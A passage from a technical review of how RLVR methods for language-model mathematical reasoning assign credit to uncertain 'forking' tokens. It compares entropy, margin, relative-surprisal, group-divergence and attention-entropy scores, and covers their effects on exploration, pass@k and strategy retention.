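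The case for sparing uncertain tokens in a failed response is that a good alternative may have been close at those points. Yeo and colleagues tested this on 20 moderately difficult problems for each of two base models. They took two correct and two wrong responses per problem, found 32-token stretches with high and low average entropy at similar points in each response, and sampled 64 new continuations from just before each stretch. In wrong responses from Qwen3-8B-Base, 15.9 per cent of continuations from before an uncertain stretch reached the right answer, compared with 3.2 per cent from before a confident one. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 16.3 and 7.0 per cent. Yeo and colleagues conclude that confident failures recur and need correcting, while responses can still recover from uncertain positions.

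A penalty can narrow the choice among the tokens it was not aimed at. Suppose a fork has three continuations with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model samples the first and fails. The update lowers that token's logit and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so the second rises four times as much as the third. If the step is large enough to raise their logits by 0.4 and 0.1, the second goes from being 4 times as likely as the third to 5.4 times as likely. A smaller penalty narrows the choice less.

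The opposing argument is that the penalty should fall where the chance of success was lost. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in failed responses, a token changes the chance of success by −ν/(1 − *V*) on average, where *V* is the chance of success before the token and ν is the forking value there. In the earlier example, where "Let" was a better opening word than "Since", *V* was 0.7 and the forking value was 0.06. Among failures, the opening word therefore lowered the chance of success by 0.06/0.3, or 20 percentage points, on average. A token at a position with no forking value has no effect, so by this accounting the penalty belongs at the forks. It will sometimes fall on the better word, because a fifth of the failures begin with "Let", but most of it will fall on "Since", which begins the other four-fifths.

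If only 3.2 per cent of continuations succeed from before a confident stretch, as in the resampling experiment, most of the chance of success may already have been lost, and penalising the stretch would punish the consequences of an earlier mistake. However, Yeo and colleagues found that responses could still recover from these stretches when the model departed from its confident continuation. It can therefore be worth training the model out of a confident bad habit even where the forking value is close to zero.

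Training results don't settle how heavily to penalise uncertain tokens in failed responses. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* reports runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that updated only one kind of token. Penalising only the uncertain tokens of failed responses led to higher average accuracy on AIME 2024 than penalising only the confident ones, and did so about 1.5 times faster. In an ablation of HAPO averaged over three trials, restoring the ordinary penalty on the uncertain tokens of failed responses lowered the six-test average from 48.6 to 47.2. This was the largest drop from any of the four changes tested, though the paper doesn't report the spread between trials. The ablation also compared a larger penalty only with an equal one, not with a smaller one.

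EAPO beats HAPO by about 7 points on the two base models, which suggests the opposite. But the two methods also differ in strength and in how they treat successes, so the gap can't be attributed to how they treat failed responses. CreditFilter gets large gains while placing almost the whole penalty on uncertain tokens, but its experiments don't include a version that reverses the ranking only for wrong responses.

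STARE offers a cleaner comparison, though for surprising tokens rather than uncertain positions. Its second variant keeps the extra reward in successful responses and reduces the penalty on the most surprising tokens in failed ones by 10 per cent. Reducing the penalty raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points across six training settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In HAPO's ablation, an adjustment of about the same size in the opposite direction gave a gain of 1.4 points.

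## Is entropy the right way to find the forks?

Most methods that target forks identify them by entropy, which takes little compute to calculate and tends to be high where the reasoning could branch. But entropy can also be high where the choice of token doesn't affect what follows, and it can be low at a token that decides the answer.

For example, entropy is high where "So" and "Thus" are equally likely, even if both lead to the same answer. A long, flat tail of unlikely tokens also raises entropy, as in the earlier example of one token with probability 0.9 and a hundred others with 0.001 each.

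By contrast, entropy is low if a model gets the order of operations wrong and writes "14" with probability 0.99 after "3 + 4 × 2 =". The entropy is about 0.06 nats, the same as if the model were equally sure of "11". The "11" is also essential to a correct solution, since any other number there would make the answer wrong.

The flat tail is the only one of these problems visible in the probabilities at the position itself. Recognising interchangeable words requires knowing what happens after each one, and recognising a confident mistake requires knowing which token is right.

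### The gap between the two likeliest tokens

MCPO (margin-credit policy optimisation) deals with the flat tail. Liu and colleagues kept EAPO's rule for dividing credit among the tokens of a response, but replaced its entropy score with one based on the margin *M*, the probability of the likeliest token minus that of the runner-up:

$$h = \operatorname{clip}\Big(\frac{0.9 - M}{0.6},\ 0,\ 1\Big)$$

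A margin of 0.9 or more scores 0, and a margin of 0.3 or less scores 1. The position with the flat tail has a margin of 0.899 and scores 0.002, while a 60/40 fork has a margin of 0.2 and scores 1. Entropy ranks the flat-tail position above the fork. The margin doesn't separate real forks from choices between interchangeable words, so "So" against "Thus" still gets the maximum score.

The fixed thresholds are another difference from EAPO, which scores each token's entropy relative to the rest of the batch. Under EAPO, the same distribution can score 0 in a batch of uncertain tokens and 1 in a batch of confident ones.

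Liu and colleagues trained MiniCPM5-2B-Base five times with each method, using a different sample of 2,048 problems each time. Average accuracy on six competition tests was 29.4 per cent with plain GRPO and 36.0 per cent with MCPO, a gain of 6.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.1 to 9.0). With Qwen3-4B-Base and three samples of problems, accuracy rose from 23.0 to 27.8 per cent, but three pairs of runs were too few for a significant result (p = 0.083). Accuracy was higher with MCPO in all eight paired comparisons. The gain was about 12 points on problems that GRPO solved in some, but no more than 75 per cent, of attempts, and close to zero on easier ones.

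MCPO has eight paired wins, more than most methods in this area, but they don't show that the margin is a better score than entropy. Liu and colleagues state that they didn't test an entropy score or a random score with the same weighting rule. In Yeo and colleagues' experiments, EAPO's entropy score gained 6.5 points over GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, so the rule itself may account for most of MCPO's gain. MCPO's training also lasted only 200 steps and adjusted small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights. Its answers were two to three times as long as GRPO's, which may explain part of the difference.

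### Surprise relative to the position

Entropy and the margin give a position the same score whichever token the model draws there. The relative surprisal index (RSI), introduced in *Which Tokens Matter?*, also depends on the token drawn. For a token *y* with probability π(*y*) at a position with entropy *H*, it is

$$\text{RSI} = 1 + \frac{\ln \pi(y)}{H}$$

Entropy is the average surprisal at the position, so a token's RSI is 0 if its surprisal equals that average, positive if its surprisal is lower and negative if it is higher. The method trains only on tokens with an RSI between −6 and an upper limit of 0.95 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.9 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

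| Distribution at the position | Entropy (nats) | MCPO's margin score | RSI of the likeliest token | RSI of a less likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.673 | 1 | 0.24 | −0.36 |
| 0.9 and a hundred at 0.001 | 0.786 | 0.002 | 0.87 | −7.8 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.82 | −81 |

With the upper limit at 0.8, the method keeps every token in the first two rows and drops every token in the last two. With the higher limits, it also keeps the most likely tokens in the last two rows. It always drops the rare token at a 99/1 position, so it can't directly correct an unlikely slip in a calculation.

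The researchers intended RSI to reconcile the entropy mask with Yang and colleagues' warning about unlikely tokens, and tested it against both. The table shows avg@32 accuracy over AIME 2024 to 2026 and AMC 2022 to 2024.

| Model | GRPO | Entropy mask | Yang and colleagues' method | RSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.2 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5 | 17.9 | 18.3 | 21.8 |
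| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.1 | 29.9 | 28.9 | 31.2 |

All the runs used the same random seed, and each model's upper limit was the one of three that scored best on these same tests. Using any one of the three limits for all the models would have cut RSI's average gain over GRPO from 2.5 points to 1.2 or 1.3. RSI still beat the entropy mask in eight of the nine combinations of model and limit. The cap of 4,096 tokens per response may have lowered the entropy mask's scores, because training with it tends to produce long solutions.

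Part of RSI's advantage comes from excluding the most surprising tokens, which has little to do with finding forks. On the 3-billion-parameter model, removing the lower limit, which excludes those tokens, reduced accuracy to 18.5, the same as GRPO. Removing the upper limit, which excludes predictable tokens, reduced it to 19.1, so the lower limit matters at least as much. A fixed range of probabilities, such as 0.1 to 0.9, did worse than GRPO, so adjusting the range to the entropy of the position does seem to matter.

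### Distance from the group's average

The method in *Beyond Entropy*, called ICT (independent combinatorial tokens), compares distributions across responses. For token *t* of response *i*, it computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence (*D*) between the model's distribution there and the average distribution at token *t* of all *G* responses to the question:

$$u_{i,t} = D\Big(\pi_{i,t}\ \Big\|\ \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\pi_{j,t}\Big)$$

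It then trains on the top 10 per cent of tokens by this score.

The formula gives every first token a score of zero, even if the choice of opening decides the answer, because all the responses begin from the same question and so have identical distributions there. Scores can rise only after the responses have diverged. Suppose that at token 50 of each of eight responses, the model puts all its probability on a single word, and that word is different in each response. Each token then scores 0.50 out of a possible 0.69, even though its entropy is zero. ICT measures how unusual a token's context is within the group, which probably explains why about half the tokens it selected had low entropy.

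ICT nonetheless beat the entropy mask in a direct comparison. On seven benchmarks, averaged over five seeds, Qwen2.5-7B reached a single-attempt accuracy of 43.0 per cent with ICT, 39.4 with GRPO and 37.5 with the mask. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 21.9 with ICT, 18.2 with GRPO and 18.7 with the mask. On the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, ICT beat GRPO by only 0.4 points.

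These comparisons have some problems. On GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's accuracy is 61.5 in the main comparison but 57.5 in the ablation, while ICT's is 66.2 in both, so ICT's gain is either 4.7 or 8.8 points. The mask also kept 20 per cent of tokens, while ICT kept 10. Training on the 90 per cent of tokens that ICT discards gave a lower single-attempt accuracy than ICT (60.6) but almost the same pass@4 (85.1, against 85.3 for ICT).

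### Planning words and whole sentences

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the important tokens by their function. Its "planning tokens" belong to phrases that steer the reasoning, for example by starting a new approach or going back to check a step. Most planning tokens have high entropy, but most high-entropy tokens aren't planning tokens, because several wordings can be plausible almost anywhere. The paper's method, HICRA, therefore gives extra credit to planning tokens instead of to all high-entropy ones.

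This criticism fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that, below the very top of the entropy ranking, choices at more uncertain positions were hardly more consequential. But a phrase that sounds strategic may not affect the answer either, since a model may write "let me check" and then repeat the same calculation.

Using entropy to decide where to branch raises a different problem. In tree-structured training, the model writes new continuations from selected points in an earlier response. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, compared ways of selecting those points. For each AIME 2026 problem, they took one response from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, selected four points in it and generated four continuations from each. The pass rate is the share of problems that at least one of the 17 responses solved, averaged over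 five repeats. Diversity is how much continuations from the same point differed in meaning.

| How the four points were selected | Pass rate (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.0 | 0.080 |
| Evenly spaced | 13.3 | 0.085 |
| Early steps that later text attends to most | 14.7 | 0.087 |
| Highest token entropy | 12.0 | 0.107 |
| Highest token entropy, at least 5% of the response apart | 14.0 | 0.104 |
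| Highest token entropy, at least 10% apart | 15.3 | 0.101 |
| Start of the sentences with the highest average entropy | 17.3 | 0.105 |

Branching at the most uncertain tokens gave the most varied text but solved fewer problems than branching at even intervals. One reason is that uncertain tokens cluster. When token entropy was used to select the branching points, 23.6 per cent of pairs were no more than 5 per cent of the response's length apart, compared with 12.9 per cent for sentence entropy and 8.9 per cent for random selection. The model therefore used much of its budget retrying the same passage.

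Sentence entropy beat token entropy by 5.3 points, or about 1.6 of the 30 problems. Spacing out the branch points closed about three-fifths of that gap. Yu and colleagues attribute the rest to sentence entropy being better at finding meaningful decisions. Sentence-level branches also start at the beginning of the sentence, which may help by letting the model redo a whole step instead of one word.

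They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base with each selection method. Accuracy on MATH500 was 63.5 per cent with sentence entropy, 61.3 with token entropy and 61.5 with random points. But clustering is mainly a problem for branching. Every new branch requires more computation, whereas an entropy mask requires no more computation to keep ten neighbouring tokens than ten scattered ones.

### Confident mistakes and indispensable tokens

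The best evidence on confident mistakes comes from on-policy distillation. A small "student" model writes the responses, as in RLVR, but training moves its next-token probabilities at every position towards those of a stronger "teacher" model. *TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) sorted positions by the student's entropy and by its KL divergence from the teacher. The student was confident (low entropy) and close to the teacher at 40 to 47 per cent of positions, and confident but far from the teacher at another 3 to 15 per cent. Examples of the latter include an arithmetic error and a step where the student repeated a general variable instead of substituting its value.

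No rule based on entropy alone can separate these two groups. Xu and colleagues found the overconfident tokens by multiplying the divergence by the student's confidence, and trained on fewer than 10 per cent of all tokens. The table compares the MATH500 scores from this method with those from training on all tokens and from training on 10 per cent of them, drawn at random in proportion to entropy.

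| Teacher and student | All tokens | 10% by entropy | Overconfident tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to 4B | 76.7 | 70.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 70B to 8B | 71.0 | 72.5 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B to 1.5B | 55.1 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

Training on a small set of overconfident tokens nearly matched training on all tokens in all three pairs, so an entropy rule discards tokens a student can learn a lot from. But training on overconfident tokens was clearly better than training on uncertain ones only in the Qwen3 pair, and even there it scored lower on AIME 2025, at 17.1 per cent against 19.2. On DeepPlanning, which tests trip planning under fixed constraints, training with a 14-billion-parameter teacher scored 12.6 on the overconfident 20 per cent of tokens, 11.7 on all tokens and 11.6 on the 20 per cent chosen by entropy.

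Xu and colleagues also combined the two signals. With entropy *h* and divergence δ both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$s = 1 - (1-h)(1-\delta)$$

which is high if either signal is high. If a confident mistake has *h* = 0.02 and δ = 0.8, it scores 0.80, while a confident token with δ = 0.01 scores 0.03. With 20 per cent of tokens, the combined score beat entropy alone on MATH500 by 3.5, 0.6 and 1.8 points in the three pairs. Some of this may come from the selection procedure, because the combined method took the highest-scoring tokens outright while the entropy method drew its tokens at random.

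Another distillation study, published in May 2026 on what it calls Rock Tokens, found no correlation between a token's entropy and whether the model could do without it.

These findings only partly apply to RLVR. They confirm that a token the model predicts confidently can be wrong or essential. But a teacher can show the student a better token that the student would almost never write, whereas in RLVR the model learns only from tokens it has sampled. If it makes the same mistake 99 times in 100, nearly every response in a group fails. Most groups then have no reward differences to learn from, however much weight the mistaken token receives. The entropy mask may therefore lose less by ignoring confident mistakes than the distillation results suggest.

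Without a teacher, the trainer also can't measure disagreement and must rely on the final score alone. EAPO uses that score when it moves the penalty in failed responses towards confident tokens. This can penalise a confident mistake, but it also penalises the many correct, routine tokens around it.

### Attention entropy

Li and colleagues use an entropy that has nothing to do with the choice of the next token. Attention weights determine how much information the model takes from each position in the text so far when it processes a token. If *a*ⱼ is the weight on position *j*, averaged over the attention heads of one layer, and *N* positions are visible, the normalised attention entropy is

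$$H^{\text{attn}} = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \ln a_j$$

It is 0 if all the attention goes to one position and 1 if the attention is spread evenly over all visible positions. With 1,000 visible positions and attention divided equally among ten of them, it is 0.33.

Across 97,995 tokens, the correlation between attention entropy and token entropy was −0.19, so each accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the other. Words such as "Wait" and "Maybe" tended to have high token entropy but concentrated attention, while words such as "divide" and "minus" were easy to predict but spread their attention over many earlier positions.

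Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on only the top fifth of tokens in each response by attention entropy. Five of the eight runs collapsed, typically into very short responses, and the first signs appeared around step 22. The three surviving runs averaged 12.3 per cent on AIME, compared with 5.8 for DAPO, but excluding the collapsed runs overstates the method's performance. All eight runs averaged 22.1 over four tests, compared with 34.4 for both DAPO and training on the top fifth by token entropy. Training on the fifth with the lowest attention entropy was stable and averaged 31.7, which was lower than training on a random fifth.

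A gentler version kept every token but gradually moved the weight from tokens with low attention entropy to tokens with high attention entropy. This worked better, averaging 37.2 ± 0.8 over three seeds, 2.8 points more than DAPO. Reversing the order gave an average of 36.9, so the order made little difference overall, although AIME accuracy fell from 9.8 to 3.8. The comparison with token entropy used a hard mask, so the gain could come from the gradual schedule as much as from attention entropy.

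### Which alternatives have beaten entropy?

MCPO's margin score was tested only against an unmodified baseline. The other measures were compared directly with token entropy, and the table shows the results in percentage points of accuracy.

| Measure | Lead over token entropy | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Relative surprisal (RSI) | 1.4 to 4.0 over the mask, three models | One seed, and a limit chosen for each model |
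| Divergence from the group's average (ICT) | 2.7 to 5.5 over the mask, three models | Different shares of tokens, and inconsistent GRPO scores |
| Sentence entropy | 2.2 in training, one model | Tests where to branch, not which tokens to train on |
| Entropy and teacher disagreement combined (TIP) | 0.6 to 3.5, three pairs of models | Distillation, with different selection procedures |
| Attention entropy, gradual schedule | 2.8 over the mask, one model | A schedule compared with a hard mask |
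| Attention entropy, top fifth only | 12.3 behind the mask, one model | Five of the eight runs collapsed |

In the RSI and ICT experiments, the entropy mask scored below plain GRPO or less than a point above it, so it was not a strong baseline. Neither set of experiments included EAPO or CreditFilter, the entropy methods with the largest reported gains on base models.

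## Does the targeting keep exploration alive?

Most comparisons so far use average accuracy over single attempts. That average can rise even as a model stops trying some lines of reasoning it used before, so it doesn't show whether targeting forking tokens keeps the model exploring several approaches to a problem during training, as intended.

### Three meanings of exploration

Papers in this area use "exploration" for three different things: average token entropy, variety among complete solutions to the same question (especially in strategy), and pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, where k is large. Entropy takes far less compute to record during training than the other two, so papers often use it as a proxy for them.

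It is a poor substitute. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains one 50/50 choice between algebra and geometry, and some 50/50 choices between interchangeable words such as "so" and "thus". Every other token is certain. The last column gives the chance that at least one of four attempts solves a problem that requires geometry.

| Strategies in use | Even choices of wording | Average entropy (nats) | Solved within four attempts |
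|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra and geometry | 100 | 0.070 | 94% |
| Algebra and geometry | 200 | 0.139 | 94% |
| Algebra only | 200 | 0.139 | 0% |
| Algebra and geometry | 0 | 0.0007 | 94% |

Average entropy doubles from the first row to the second, but the strategies stay the same. In the third row the geometry strategy has disappeared, yet the average barely changes. The last row has almost no entropy but keeps both strategies, because a single fork between two equally likely strategies adds only 0.0007 nats to the average over a response this long.

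Pass@k is closer to what matters, but it scores only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but a difference of one solved AIME problem at 256 attempts still means little.

### Entropy during training

The case that the entropy mask helps exploration rests on average entropy, which Wang and colleagues found to be higher when training on the most uncertain 20 per cent of tokens than on 10, 50 or 100 per cent. The lower entropy at 10 per cent is hard to explain if training on confident tokens reduces entropy, since leaving out more of those tokens should have preserved more entropy. Wang and colleagues suggest that using only 10 per cent leaves out some tokens that are useful for exploration. Their main results are average accuracies, which can't show whether the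 extra entropy came from new strategies or new wording.

The entropy curves from Zhao and colleagues show that entropy and accuracy are only loosely connected. In the nine runs they plotted, including CreditFilter's, average entropy fell to about 0.1 nats within 25 steps. CreditFilter's entropy then recovered, so an early collapse is not always permanent. The entropy stayed between 0.7 and 2.2 nats for two hundred steps, jumped briefly to 4.4 nats around step 290, and came back down by step 307.

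The recovery in entropy probably doesn't depend on targeting forks, because DAPO's entropy also rose again and stayed above 3 nats after step 263. GRPO's entropy collapsed in a run that used the tighter upper clipping limit of 0.2. Yet GRPO and DAPO finished with almost the same accuracy.

| Run | Entropy late in training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Collapsed | 83.3 | 26.3 | 18.4 |
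| CreditFilter | Mostly intermediate, with one spike | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| DAPO | Above 3 nats | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |

These are single runs, but they make it hard to argue that more entropy is better in itself.

Average entropy can also rise without the model becoming much less certain at any given position. Zhao and colleagues trained CreditFilter's step-250 checkpoint for five more steps, and the average entropy of its new responses rose from 2.08 to 3.27 nats. On responses written before those five steps, its entropy rose by only 0.017 nats per token. Nearly all of the increase came from the model writing different text, which led it into contexts where it was less certain. With equal token weights, entropy rose less on new responses (from 2.07 to 2.58 nats) but more on the old ones (by 0.077 nats per token).

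### Problems solved in many attempts

*Reasoning with Exploration* reports the most complete pass@k results for a method that targets forks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within 256 attempts on AIME, 128 on AMC and 16 on MATH500. "Shaping" is the paper's method of adding an entropy term to the advantage.

| Model and training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
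| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 50.0 | 66.7 | 90.4 | 88.8 |
| GRPO | 50.0 | 46.7 | 91.6 | 65.4 |
| GRPO with a uniform entropy bonus | 50.0 | 50.0 | 90.4 | 70.4 |
| GRPO with shaping | 53.3 | 56.7 | 91.6 | 74.0 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 46.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| PPO with shaping | 56.7 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 50.7 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 88.6 |
| GRPO | 57.4 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 94.6 |
| GRPO with shaping | 63.6 | 80.0 | 95.2 | 94.8 |

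Scores were higher with shaping than with the same algorithm alone in ten of the twelve comparisons, equal in one and lower in one. The drop, on AIME 2024 with the mathematics model, was one problem, while the general model's gain from 46.7 to 56.7 was three problems.

MATH500 is more informative because it has 500 problems. The untrained general model solved 54.4 per cent of them on a single attempt and 88.8 per cent within 16. After GRPO, single-attempt accuracy was almost unchanged at 55.3 per cent, but 16 attempts reached only 65.4. Training had therefore made the model's attempts overlap much more in the problems they solved. Shaping raised the 16-attempt score to 74.0, recovering just over a third of the loss.

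Shaping kept more problems solvable than plain GRPO did, with about half the average entropy. The uniform bonus raised entropy but scored below shaping on all four tests.

Jiang and colleagues tested SIREN, which confines the entropy bonus to forks, with the same numbers of attempts and added OlympiadBench with 128. On MATH500, AMC and OlympiadBench, SIREN's lead grew with the number of attempts, and at 256 attempts it was the best method on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024 it fell slightly behind some baselines, although it had the highest average accuracy and majority-vote score.

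During training, pass@16 on the test problems fell in the runs that lost their entropy early, including SIREN with the weaker coefficient of 0.001, and rose in the SIREN run with 0.005. But KL-Cov, which restrains high-covariance tokens instead of giving forks a bonus, also preserved both entropy and pass@16 well, though it required extra computation.

As further evidence of variety, Jiang and colleagues report that the original model assigned higher perplexity to SIREN's responses than to those of Dr.GRPO or the uniform bonus. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. SIREN's responses are therefore less typical of the original model, but they don't necessarily differ from one another, because a model that wrote the same unusual solution every time would also score high.

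### New ability, or old ability used more reliably?

Average accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems once in a hundred attempts. Its average accuracy is 1 per cent, but its pass@256 is 92 per cent. Training then raises its success rate on the first problem to 50 per cent and lowers it to zero on the second. Average accuracy is now 25 per cent, and pass@256 has fallen to 50 per cent. The model is much more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it hasn't learned to solve anything new.

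According to *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RLVR mostly makes models better at finding solutions the base model could already reach, and can reduce the number of problems solved at large *k*. The general model in *Reasoning with Exploration* largely fits this description. Even with shaping, it scored 10 points lower on AIME 2024 and nearly 15 lower on MATH500 after GRPO than before training, so the targeting mainly made the drop smaller.

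The results on AIME 2025 and with the mathematics model are more favourable. *Reasoning with Exploration* reports that shaping exceeded the base model's ceiling on AIME 2025, and it did so in all three setups, by one to four problems. With the mathematics model, though, plain GRPO already scored above the untrained model on all four tests. Scoring above the untrained model also doesn't prove new mathematical ability, because learning to finish within the length limit would raise pass@k by itself. In Zhao and colleagues' evaluation, untrained Qwen3-8B-Base reached that limit without giving an answer in 22.5 per cent of its attempts at AIME 2024.

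MCPO, which gives more credit to tokens where the two most likely options are close in probability, has the largest reported gain when the model gets many attempts at each problem. Liu and colleagues averaged pass@k over six tests and over training runs on different samples of problems.

| Model | GRPO, one attempt | MCPO, one attempt | GRPO, 32 attempts | MCPO, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
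| MiniCPM5-2B-Base | 29.4 | 35.9 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 23.0 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 58.6 |

MCPO's lead over GRPO on MiniCPM grew from 6.5 points with one attempt to 13.8 with 32. If MCPO had only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve with GRPO, the lead should have shrunk as GRPO got more attempts at those problems.

Hard problems help to explain the growth. GRPO's five MiniCPM runs never solved 71 of the 297 problems in a first set of 80 attempts. In a separate set of attempts, GRPO solved these problems 0.3 per cent of the time and MCPO 2.9 per cent. That difference adds little to average accuracy, but repeated attempts magnify it. At those rates, GRPO could solve on average at most 9 per cent of these problems in 32 attempts, and MCPO at most 61 per cent. They would reach these maximums only if every problem were equally hard, and the real figures are probably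 well below them.

Liu and colleagues didn't report scores for the untrained models or measure the variety of the responses, so their results don't show whether MCPO taught the model something new or kept abilities that GRPO destroyed. MCPO's longer responses may also have helped.

### Telling useful rare tokens from noise

A strategy can disappear because the tokens that begin it become too rare to sample. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) calls these valuable but unlikely tokens "reasoning sparks" and argues that exploration collapses because training systematically eliminates them. Protecting every rare token would also protect the meaningless ones that make a uniform entropy bonus fail.

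The paper's method, Lp-Reg (low-probability regularisation), uses probability to separate meaningful unlikely tokens from irrelevant ones, which are less probable on average. It filters out tokens presumed to be noise and regularises the policy towards those that remain, so that training doesn't eliminate them. For example, a model might continue a calculation with probability 0.97, write "Wait" with probability 0.02, and spread the last 0.01 over thousands of stray tokens. "Wait" is then thousands of times more likely than a typical stray token.

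SIREN's entropy regularisation would not apply to "Wait" here, because a top-p mask set at 95 per cent removes that token. A method that selects positions by entropy may also skip this position, since the model puts nearly all its probability on one token there.

With Lp-Reg, training continued productively for around 3,000 steps, and test accuracy was 2.66 percentage points higher than with the baselines. But its probability filter separates useful tokens from noise only on average. If earlier updates have already made a useful token as improbable as the noise, the filter can't distinguish the two. The accuracy gain also doesn't show how many different ways of solving a problem the model retained.

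### Entropy in correct and wrong responses

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* asks which uncertainty training removes. Let *Y* be a complete response, *R* its result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and *p* the chance of success. The entropy over complete responses then splits exactly into three parts:

$$H(Y) = H(R) + p\,H(Y\mid R=1) + (1-p)\,H(Y\mid R=0)$$

The first part is the uncertainty about whether the response will be correct, which is zero if the model always or never succeeds. The other two are the variety among correct responses and the variety among wrong ones. Average token entropy has only two parts, the averages for correct and wrong responses, weighted by how often each occurs.

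Suppose correct responses average 0.2 nats of entropy per token and wrong ones 0.6. If the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the overall average is 0.48 nats. If training raises success to 70 per cent and changes nothing else, the average falls by a third, to 0.32, only because the model makes fewer mistakes.

The assumption that wrong responses are more uncertain is well supported. The study trained Qwen2.5-3B and 7B once with each of six algorithms, on 8,000 problems. In all 12 models it compared, wrong responses had higher token entropy than correct ones. Hard questions could produce both more mistakes and more uncertainty, so the study repeated the comparison within questions that had at least eight correct and eight wrong responses (40 to 57 questions per model). The difference remained in all 12 models and was statistically clear in 10. A method that keeps average entropy high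 may therefore mostly preserve uncertainty in wrong responses.

The covariance formula of Cui and colleagues predicts changes in total entropy very well, but it can't identify which uncertainty is worth keeping. It got the direction of the entropy change between successive checkpoints right in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7 per cent in the size of the change. Positive covariance lowers entropy, and roughly the top 1 per cent of tokens accounted for 70 to 99 per cent of it in failed responses but only 5 to 18 per cent in correct ones. This fits the earlier calculation that the most extreme covariance scores come mainly from failed responses.

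### Counting the strategies

Even among correct responses, variety can mean different mathematics or the same mathematics in different words. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* therefore groups correct responses with valid reasoning by their core strategy. A model judged whether the reasoning was valid, and people checked samples of both the judgements and the groupings. If *q* is the share of responses that use each strategy *z*, the effective number of strategies is

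$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_z q(z)\ln q(z)\Big)$$

The effective number of strategies, *N*, is 2 when a model uses two strategies equally often. If their shares become 90 and 10 per cent, *N* falls to 1.38, so the model has retained 69 per cent of its effective strategies. Rewording a solution does not change *N*.

The table compares this retention with performance on MATH500. EP-GRPO targets tokens by entropy most directly. It scales each token's advantage by the token's entropy and adds a signal from a reference model. GTPO in the table is a method by Simoni and colleagues that limits entropy growth, not the GTPO of Tan and colleagues described earlier.

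| Method | 3B: pass@64 | 3B: strategies retained | 7B: one attempt | 7B: pass@64 | 7B: strategies retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.8 | 100% | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100% |
| GRPO | 93.0 | 94.2% | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 91.2 | 91.1% | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 93.2 | 96.0% | 72.8 | – | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 93.6 | 94.8% | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 93.2 | 99.9% | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2% |
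| GTPO | 85.6 | 83.7% | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9% |

(Clip-Cov's 7B results come from a checkpoint before its training broke down.)

Every method lost some strategies, but none lost nearly all of them. For a question with two equally common strategies at the start, GTPO's 84 per cent at 3 billion parameters would mean a split of about 79 to 21. GTPO kept this variety even though its token entropy fell almost to zero early in training, as in the last row of the first table in this section. It also had the lowest pass@64 at both sizes.

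Methods that retained more strategies generally solved more problems within 64 attempts (pass@64). The rank correlation was 0.81 across six methods at 3 billion parameters and 1.00 across five at 7 billion. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* treats this result as exploratory because there were so few methods and only one run of each. Strategy retention had no such link with single-attempt accuracy. At both sizes, DAPO retained fewer strategies than any method except GTPO, but it had the highest single-attempt accuracy at 7 billion parameters. Its clip-higher rule is often described as a way to preserve exploration, but it did no better than plain GRPO on strategy retention or pass@64.

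EP-GRPO retained the most strategies at both sizes, and its 7-billion-parameter model matched the untrained one at 64 attempts. This is the most direct evidence that targeting uncertain tokens can preserve distinct ways of solving a problem. But two of EP-GRPO's developers also wrote this study, and the method's reference-model signal may account for some of the effect. The training was also light, with a single pass over the data and small add-on matrices (LoRA). GRPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by only 1.8 points at 64 attempts here, compared with a 23-point drop at 16 attempts in *Reasoning with Exploration*, so these runs may have done much less to narrow the model's range of strategies.

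The comparison also leaves out the entropy mask, SIREN, CreditFilter and MCPO. The pass@k results for SIREN and MCPO are reasonable evidence that targeting keeps more problems solvable with repeated sampling than the baselines do. The evidence for the mask and CreditFilter is entropy and average accuracy, neither of which can distinguish a different strategy from a rewording of the same one.

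## What happens to fluency and answer length?

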